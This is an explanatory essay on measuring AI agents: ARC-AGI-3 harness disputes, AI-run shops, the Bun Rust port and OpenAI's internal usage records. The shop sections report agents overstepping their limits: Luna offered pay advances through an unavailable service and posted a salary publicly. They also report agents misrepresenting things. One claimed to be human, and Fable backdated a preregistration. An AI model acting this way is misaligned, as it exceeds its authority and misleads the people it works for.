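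ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines why two models from before the rise did poorly. AI tools compared 160 recorded games with written solutions, and people checked the findings. Both models scored below 0.5% on the semi-private games. Most often, they noticed what an action did but didn't work out how it could help them win. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth move that one key rotated a container and another poured paint from it, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply.

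Models sometimes completed a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed despite this mistake, but the next required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model kept to its theory and never recovered. An evaluator who counted only completed levels would have recorded the first as evidence of learning.

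There is some disagreement about whether such failures come from poor planning. The subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes performance on ARC-AGI-3 to perception, since a model receives each picture as a grid of numbers. ARC Prize had argued in March that perception was not the obstacle. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that outside researchers designed by hand, so it could evidently use the grid once it had a suitable strategy. On another game it scored 0% with and without the harness, and either explanation could be right there.

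With Astra, ARC Prize found that frontier models tend to play at about human efficiency once they understand a game's mechanics. It had expected AI systems to need far more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. The finding helps explain why scores rose so quickly. A model that half understands a game may finish almost no levels, and the squared penalty removes most of the credit for those it finishes slowly. Going from five times the baseline's actions to twice the baseline raises a level's score from 4% to 25%, and matching the baseline raises it to 100%. The scores of early 2026 therefore made the gap to human performance look wider than it turned out to be in the following months.

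By November the best models had saturated ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 used a provider adapter. Smaller models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles show examples of the rule, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The ability to infer a rule from examples chosen by someone else is evidently not enough to find one by experiment.

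### Whether memory supplied by a harness counts

Astra's two scores differ because the two harnesses preserve different parts of its history. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary.

OpenAI had argued for retained reasoning and compaction in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. With both features, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings was the fairest way to compare models,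 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

For Astra, ARC Prize tested both harnesses at every setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

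TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises the top row. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. A model using no reasoning effort should have little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may have come from how the adapter handles the record of the game. ARC Prize changed both features together, so its scores can't separate their effects.

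But the harness was only part of the cause. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's July test and reached only 38.3%, on games that ARC Prize considers easier. In May, a version of the OpenClaw agent harness with memory and code tools scored 5.2% on those public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Memory helps only if the model records useful information. The notes Astra wrote when using the Standard harness were unusually dense, with its own shorthand for object positions, controls and the order of planned moves.

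Whether the memory counts as part of the system's ability depends on what the harness contributes. ARC Prize has published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so its score comes entirely from the recording. The hand-designed harness that took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% contained strategy supplied by its designers, and it did not carry over to every game. The Provider Adapter preserves what the model itself worked out, without adding moves or strategy, and it helped on games that OpenAI's engineers had not seen. It also removes a handicap that the human testers did not have, because they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

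These are good reasons to count the memory as part of Astra's ability when measuring what a customer's agent can do, because OpenAI uses the same features in its own products. The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other models tested on the Standard harness. TNW admits that it, like much of the press, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about eight weeks. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, but still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

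Tools that a model makes for itself are harder to classify. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and predicting patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize attributes the result to the model and its tools together.

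### Why ARC Prize does not treat the score as proof of AGI

ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove a system to be an AGI. Every game is deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each has fixed mechanics and a definite end. An agent can therefore trust the result of a single experiment and know for certain when it has won. By contrast, a manager who changes a shop's prices can't tell from one week's sales whether the change worked, and may also have to decide what counts as success.

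Training on similar tasks is another reason for caution. ARC Prize believes that developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on many tasks like those in its two earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3, for example, used the benchmark's usual number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. To make such training less useful, ARC Prize designed the private games of ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones. Practice on thousands of similar games could still teach a model general habits for playing them. Its score would then be evidence of skill at unfamiliar grid games, but weaker evidence of skill at unfamiliar work.

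### A hierarchy of failures at work

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models in a more ordinary setting to find which abilities agents lack. They gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts built by the company Surge AI. Domain experts wrote the tasks, and a language model marked the results using detailed human rubrics. The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 61% of the tasks. Ritchie and colleagues derived five capability levels from the failures.

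| Level | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Tool use | Nova 1 Pro entered "gold", a loyalty tier, as a customer's ID number |
| 2. Planning and goal formation | Two models entered a product's name where a search needed its ID, instead of looking up the ID first |
| 3. Adaptability | Three models searched for "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database had "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop didn't carry those cards |
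| 4. Groundedness (keeping to the facts at hand) | Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from August 2024, although its instructions gave the date as September 2025 |
| 5. Common-sense reasoning | GPT-5 tried to rename an account when a customer was only giving her name so that it could find her details |

Weaker models failed mostly at levels 1 and 2, and stronger ones at levels 4 and 5. Ritchie and colleagues call the order of the levels empirically derived, but they published no count of failures at each level and leave that analysis to future work. They also say the abilities overlap and can develop in parallel. For now, the hierarchy is a classification with some supporting examples, though further analysis may establish it as an empirical finding.

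The order partly reflects the sequence of steps in a task. An agent has to retrieve a customer's message before it can interpret it. If a weak model fails at the retrieval, its common sense remains untested, as Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge. The model's failures would then cluster at level 1 even if its common sense were excellent.

Assigning failures to levels also requires judgement. When asked to find customers who were gamers, GPT-5 searched all of August's orders one day at a time and then looked up the products individually. It would have been better to identify the gaming products first. Ritchie and colleagues count this as a failure of common sense, but choosing a poor sequence of actions over a better one is also a failure of planning. Similarly, entering a product's name in the field for its ID could count as poor tool use. If other evaluators sorted the failures differently,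 strong models might seem to have a planning problem.

Testing each ability separately would show whether the order is real. Five abilities that a model either has or lacks can combine in 32 ways, but a strict order allows only six, from none to all five. If nearly all models fell into those six, and independent evaluators agreed on where each model belonged, the hierarchy would be a finding about AI systems. A model with strong common sense and unreliable tool use would be evidence against it.

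Such tests would also have to control for difficulty. The shop required a model to adapt only by trying another search when "Vortex Labs" returned nothing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 2025. Opus 4.7, a newer model from the same company, scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3 because it could not revise its theories of unfamiliar games. Both tasks require adaptability, but ARC-AGI-3 requires so much more that passing the shop task is little evidence that a model can pass it. The same is true of planning tasks, which range from looking up a product's ID before searching for orders to rearranging 477 blocks.

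## Long autonomous runs on business, software and research work

The customer-support agents that Ritchie and colleagues tested handled one request and then started afresh. An agent that runs a shop for months has to live with the results of its own earlier decisions, such as a bad order or a day off that leaves nobody at the till. Besides planning, it needs a memory that outlasts its context window, and it has to notice and fix its own errors. It must also keep to the goal its owner set, stay within the authority it was given, and judge when to ask a person and when its work is good enough.

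### Shops run by AI agents

Most of the published experiments come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI systems on real-world tasks. It began with a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, had models run a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each job is easy by itself, but a run takes more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most of its runs, but every model had some runs that broke down, often after it misread a delivery schedule or lost track of an order.

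In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't get its products into the machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, sent urgent e-mails to an "Executive Team" and, in message 245 of 1,076, announced that the business was closing. The simulation kept charging fees, which the model reported as unauthorised. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when a model's context window filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them. The model needed to question its explanation of what had gone wrong.

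Anthropic and Andon Labs then tested an agent in a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), it lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let Anthropic's staff talk it into steep discounts. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven vending machines, six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales (not profits).

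In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received $100,000, a company card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs.

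A boutique run by an AI bot called Luna lost about $13,000 in its first month, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It also failed to schedule any staff for three days, so the shop stayed shut.

Later reports disagree about the loss. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays the New York Times, says Luna was down $62,000 after four months. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* says the balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200, a loss of $38,800. An SFGate reporter who visited in September put the remaining balance at a similar $60,000, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Someone may have mistaken the remaining balance for the loss, or the larger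 figure may include costs that the smaller one leaves out, such as the $30,000 in rent for four months.

A loss of either size is weak evidence about Luna's ability, because many new shops lose money at first and nobody opened a matching shop under a human manager. *AutoVend* (2026), a simulation published in October, compares five agents with a program that controls stock using fixed rules. The agents manage a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse, and every restocking requires a paid visit. Four of the five did worse than the program. Their ability to read messages and reason about unusual situations did not make up for weaker stock control.

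### What a long run demands of an agent

The clearest memory failure at Andon Market involved an attendance policy that Luna had written months earlier and lost track of. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna took no contractual action. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The policy was still in Luna's memory, so more storage would not have helped. Luna had no reliable way to recognise that it needed to search.

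GPT-6 Astra did this better in the games of ARC-AGI-3, where it wrote dense notes on the rules and used them on later moves. But in a game, the player faces the same kind of situation on every turn. A shop manager may not need a particular note for months, and by then the day's messages may contain nothing that points to it.

Luna also failed to correct errors that people could see at once. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asked an employee to remove it. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had similar problems with its agent, Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned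 tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. Mona responded to each problem, but its solutions created new ones, which the staff had to point out.

Keeping to a goal is hard when every decision looks reasonable. Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that forced the shop to close. Giving one employee a day off is kind and costs little, but granting every request conflicts with the instruction to make a profit, which Luna didn't take into account. Petersson blamed the losses on lenient management and a lack of business intuition. Customers can deliberately exploit the same weakness. Wall Street Journal reporters talked a vending agent into giving away its entire stock. The giveaways included a PlayStation, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*.

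Luna also went beyond what it was able or entitled to do. It offered an employee an advance on her pay through Venmo, a payment service where it had no account, and posted an employee's salary in a public channel. By contrast, a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, asked before it acted. Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, describes in the newsletter One Useful Thing how he told it to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas, chose a service for equipment sales representatives and read the public agendas of 201 local governments. It asked Mollick for permission before sending any of those governments a request for records. He stopped the trial at that point, so it doesn't show whether Fable could have run the business.

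An agent on a long run has to judge when to ask for help, because asking too often saves nobody any work and asking too rarely may mean days spent on a false assumption. Luna, the agent that runs the shop Andon Market, writes in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website, that it makes dozens of decisions a day and asks "the Board" when it meets broken tools, missing capabilities or strategic uncertainty. That rule works only if the agent recognises when its own approach is failing. For months, Luna responded to an employee's lateness with warnings and extra training, and it reconsidered only after Andon Labs stepped in.

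An OpenAI demonstration suggests that newer models are better at asking for information they need. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that the task was to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The previous model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. The newer model, Astra, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. OpenAI chose and edited the clips, so they show that Astra can ask a good question but not how often it does.

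Asking a person to check an assumption becomes more valuable as jobs get longer. Suppose a question takes one minute of the person's time and a wrong assumption wastes the whole job. Asking is then worthwhile on a 13-minute job if the assumption has more than about an 8% chance of being wrong, and on a 40-hour job if the chance is more than about 0.04%. An agent can't ask about every assumption that uncertain, so on a long job it has to work out which few would ruin the result if they were wrong.

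Finally, an agent has to judge its own work. When Mollick asked Fable to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game in which the user rang bells. Fable noticed neither problem, but it fixed each within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, so it evidently lacked judgement rather than skill.

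### The port of Bun

Software engineers can often replace that judgement with tests. Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, because Rust rules out many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. The old code had 535,496 lines, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew it well would have needed about a year to rewrite it (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). He did it in 11 days in May 2026 with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, most of them a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

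| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Sumner discussed the translation with Claude for about three hours, and Claude wrote a guide |
| Trial | agents translated 3 of the 1,448 files |
| Translation | agents translated all the files in about two days, but nothing compiled |
| Compilation | agents fixed about 1,600 errors in about 12 hours |
| Testing | the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days |
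| Completion | every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the code |

The translation and compilation times come from an engineer's reading of the project in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

Bun's large existing test suite made it possible to check the port. The tests are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they work the same way whether Bun itself is written in Zig or Rust. One full run on Linux makes nearly 1.4 million checks. The agents therefore had an exact standard of success that they hadn't written themselves. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running, and reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any.

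Separate reviewer agents caught errors before testing, providing an independent check that Luna and Mona lacked. At least two reviewed the work of each agent that wrote code. They saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the code compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same piece of memory twice. A reviewer spotted the error and proposed a fix.

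The project represented three years of one person's work, far more than the working week that METR estimates as the time horizon of the best models. But no agent had to keep track of the whole project. The average file had about 370 lines, the old code showed what each part should do, and the guide settled the difficult choices in advance. MAKER, the harness that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, also divided a huge task into small steps and checked each one. The Bun port shows that this approach can work on valuable commercial software when someone can describe the steps.

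Sumner did much of the work that a fully autonomous system would have to do itself. He spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions. Soon after translation began, agents that shared a folder started to overwrite one another's work, so he had Claude forbid the commands that caused this. Later the agents wrote long comments to justify makeshift solutions, and he told the reviewers to reject any code that needed such a comment. The computer also ran out of disk space and crashed several times. A single agent could perhaps have fixed each of these problems, but in this project Sumner noticed the pattern and changed the process.

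The cost was about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, excluding Sumner's time and the work after the merge. That is probably less than three engineers' pay for a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the time estimate is his own. The result is easier to confirm, because Willison (2026) searched the installed copy of Claude Code in July and found 563 names of Rust source files, evidence that the new version was already in use on other people's computers.

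### Passing tests and getting work accepted

Tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for. After the merge, Bun's developers found 19 faults that the port had introduced, although every test had passed. One piece of code did necessary work inside a check that Rust removes from finished programs, so the feature worked in the developers' version but broke in the one users received. An agent had also left in place a temporary value that cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The team has fixed all 19 faults, a small number for a program of this size.

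In ordinary software work, the gap between passing tests and acceptance has been much wider. In August 2025 METR reported on 18 real tasks from open-source projects that it had given to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them. When METR's reviewers read that code, they found none of it ready to merge into the project's main version. It often lacked its own tests or documentation, or fell short of the project's standards for clear code.

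METR followed this up in March 2026 with code from newer agents. Maintainers of several open-source projects reviewed fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and would have rejected about half of them. If that share held for all passing fixes, an agent that scores 80% on the benchmark would produce an acceptable fix about 40% of the time. The two studies used different tasks and reviewers, so they don't show how quickly the gap is closing.

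The Bun port avoided many of the usual reasons for rejection. Maintainers normally decide whether new code suits the structure of their project, but Sumner had asked for a near-literal translation that kept the old structure. He says anyone who understands the Zig code can understand the Rust. The person who designed the process also decided whether to accept the work. A maintainer who received a million lines from a stranger might have refused to read them, even if all the tests passed.

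The level that the port demonstrates is therefore better described as "can translate a large program, with an expert in charge, when a thorough set of tests already exists" than as "can complete a three-year software project". To build a new program of that size, an agent would also have to decide what the program should do and write tests to check that it does so.

### Freelance projects and research

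The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work for six projects (2.5%).

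That was far below what METR's results suggested. Half of the projects had taken the professionals 11.5 hours or less. If success fell with task length as it does on METR's tasks, an agent with GPT-5's three-hour horizon would complete roughly a quarter to a third of tasks that take 11.5 hours. Part of the difference comes from the kind of work, since many of the projects require the agent to check pictures, sound or three-dimensional models. The standard for success also contributes, because a client won't accept a nearly finished building plan. The launch score is older than every model released in 2026, so it is only a baseline for later agents.

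Research adds another difficulty because the researcher has to decide what would count as a good answer. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

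Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The original authors may also have been stricter than an ordinary referee, since they had already answered the questions in their own way. Even so, the agents could do the programming and run the experiments but fell short in turning the results into research that experts would accept, a difference that a single score would hide. METR found a similar gap in November, when models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgement.

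Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to find an open question in entrepreneurship research, register its hypothesis in advance, write a paper and have other agents criticise it. Fable studied what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the design was clever and, on a first reading, better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students.

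He also judged the paper unpublishable as it stood. It was 182 pages long because Fable had answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. Fable also hadn't really registered its plans, because it kept them inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. This loses the main benefit of registration, which is to prevent the results from shaping the hypothesis.

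More critics would not necessarily have improved the paper. Each criticism gave Fable a clear task it could complete, and the paper grew longer every time. Somebody had to decide which criticisms mattered and when to stop. The Bun port used tests for this. The paper had no equivalent, and Mollick says no human, himself included, had fully checked the results.

### Consistency over repeated runs

An agent that does a job well once may fail when it tries again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) treats consistency across attempts as one of four parts of reliability, along with robustness to small changes in the task, predictability of failures, and safety, which includes how much harm the failures do. The paper tested 14 models on two agent benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly, even though the models had become much more capable.

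One simple measure of consistency is how often two runs of the same task have the same outcome. Two runs always agree if an agent always completes the same half of its tasks, but they agree only half the time if it has an even chance on every task. In the second case, an employer can't learn from experience which tasks are safe to give the agent.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same instructions and simulated vending machine in all its Vending-Bench runs, yet made a profit in most and tried to close the business in another. Such differences matter more in long runs, because later decisions build on earlier ones. A small misunderstanding early in a run can lead to hundreds of messages based on it.

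Luna's failure in one real shop doesn't show how often it would succeed, because even an agent that would make a profit in seven shops out of ten would lose money in the other three. Andon Labs has since released Pion, a platform on which other people can hand a business over to an agent, partly to observe many more experiments than it could run itself. If it publishes all the results, including those of businesses that closed early, they could show how often agents succeed.

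### Whether single cases are chosen for effect

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the Andon Market shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. The SFGate reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and thought the experiment wasn't set up to yield proper results. Backlund and Petersson told Observer that they want to find out what agents can't yet do and use this to improve benchmarks. Both views can be right, since the shop brings attention to Andon Labs, which sells tests of AI, whether Luna does well or badly.

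Andon Labs announced its shop before anyone knew how it would turn out, so it couldn't decide whether to publicise the shop based on the result. But journalists choose which of Luna's thousands of decisions to report, and they are more likely to report an order of 1,000 toilet seat covers than a correct order of greeting cards. The number of odd purchases in the press is therefore weak evidence of Luna's error rate. The financial results are less open to this selection, but reports of them need a common accounting method.

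Sumner published his account of the Bun port after it had succeeded, and engineers whose ports failed have less reason to write about them. A single well-documented success can't show how often such projects would work, but it is enough to show that one can. Sumner also helped readers judge the case by describing the false starts and the 19 faults, and by disclosing that he works for Anthropic.

The cases also differ in how much of the work the AI did. Felix Carson, a clerk at Andon Market, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" with an AI, Luna, that has a checklist. When Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the instruction because the sales floor would be left unattended. He has probably prevented errors that would otherwise have counted against Luna. Another employee, Kaia Rivera, said she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets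 things. An evaluator who saw only the shop's accounts would credit Luna with the results of its employees' judgement.

The two cases also used different models. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model even when the shop opened, while Sumner translated Bun with one that the company hadn't yet released. These two cases alone therefore don't show that AI is good at software and bad at business. Testing that would require having a model as strong as Sumner's run a shop for as long as Luna.

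Benchmarks are better for comparing models, but their designers have to decide in advance what to measure. Few designers would have thought to check whether a manager would look up its own attendance policy three months after writing it. Now that the problem has appeared at Andon Market, an evaluator could build a test in which an agent writes a policy in the first week of a simulated business and an employee breaks it in the tenth. Repeating the test a hundred times would show how often an agent remembers its own rules, which can't be determined from one shop.

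## Records of real use, inside and outside AI companies

Andon Market and the Bun port are single cases, so they can't show how often agents succeed at ordinary work. AI companies can estimate this from their own records, because their employees hand tasks to agents every day. Such records are also worth studying because, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues, public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development. One of its examples is CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation 15 months later, but reproducing research is only a prerequisite for doing original research.

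### How records of use differ from tests

An evaluator designing a test chooses the tasks, writes the instructions and decides in advance what counts as success. Employees using an agent in their work choose their own tasks, may describe them vaguely and can step in partway through, and the agent's success has to be judged afterwards. OpenAI uses an AI system it calls an agentic classifier to judge success, and groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need.

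The classifier can't always tell how a task ended, and OpenAI leaves those cases out. Suppose agents clearly succeed at 40 out of 100 tasks, clearly fail at 40, and have unclear results on the other 20. The reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

The success rate also depends on which tasks employees delegate. It rises if they stop delegating tasks that agents do badly, even if the agents stay the same, and it can fall while agents improve if employees start delegating harder tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and three-quarters of its tasks are easy. Its overall success rate is 65%. A better agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, but employees now give it three hard tasks for every easy one, so its overall rate is 52.5%. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this problem, because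 two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

### OpenAI's research tasks

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

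It also allows for human help, which agents often needed. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. For example, if agents succeeded at 40 out of 100 such tasks, they did fewer than 20 of those 40 without help.

In November OpenAI published estimates of how often agents complete research tasks on their own. The first two rows of the table give these estimates. The last two rows come from drawing a logistic curve like METR's through those estimates, assuming that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

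| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

If the October curve held for longer tasks, agents working without help would complete a task of three eight-hour days about 17% of the time. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim that its system can do tasks of a few days, since an intern works under direction.

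As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, the mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise since March may come from better delegation. OpenAI could measure this effect by giving its October agents the tasks its staff delegated in March. Any improvement would have to come from the agents and their tools.

Success rates also varied widely between kinds of work. The rates for technical questions and for building training and test environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI.

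| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, concludes that agents struggle with core software engineering. The rates are consistent with this, but task length could explain part of the difference. Checking on a training run might take a person ten minutes, while writing code for running models might take days. Either way, an average over all research tasks would be a poor guide for a team that mostly writes this kind of code.

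Other records confirm that agents have become useful. At list prices, the median researcher's use of agents would have cost more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as long as at the start of OpenAI's series. These totals don't measure how good the work is, because they also include agents that make no progress.

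The decline in requests for human help is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a model's ratings. OpenAI's researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI doesn't believe the questions moved to another channel run by people. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. That trade was hypothetical, so the answer is better evidence of enthusiasm than of output.

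People still supply most of the direction. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. The share of text is an imperfect measure, since a decision that sets a year's work may take one sentence. In interviews reported by iXBT, researchers who worked on safety and the later stages of training also credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But some who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage, had developed ideas jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said it had suggested important ones.

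### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Google DeepMind published a similar chart of success by task length when it released Gemini 4 Argon, though only for one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He put the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

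The benchmark figures are extrapolations. METR's tasks are too short for the newest models, so Naam inferred the models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's latest update implies a similar 80% horizon for GPT-6 Astra of 4 to 8 hours, which is 15 to 30 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

The largest correction is probably for who is assumed to do the task. METR's times come from people new to the project, who in its own comparison took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers, a 16-minute task there might take METR's testers between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. OpenAI's gap of 33 would then shrink to between about 2 and 7, and Google's gap of 41 to between about 2 and 8. Naam puts this difference at up to tenfold and replies that his gaps are larger. He is right that it can't explain the whole gap, but it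 may explain most of it. METR's comparison covered only a few tasks, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

Ambiguous requests and faulty tools also lower success in real use, and they shorten the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 10% of requests are impossible for any agent. An agent then has to complete 89% of the possible requests to succeed at 80% overall. With a slope like that of the October curve, the measured 80% horizon would be about two-thirds shorter than if every request were possible, while the 50% horizon would be less than a third shorter. If 20% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete every possible request to reach 80%.

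Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for tool errors, so the 16 minutes already includes part of this correction. The adjustment makes sense for measuring an agent's ability. The unadjusted rate is more useful to an employer who wants to know how much work will get done, because ambiguous requests and broken tools will still occur.

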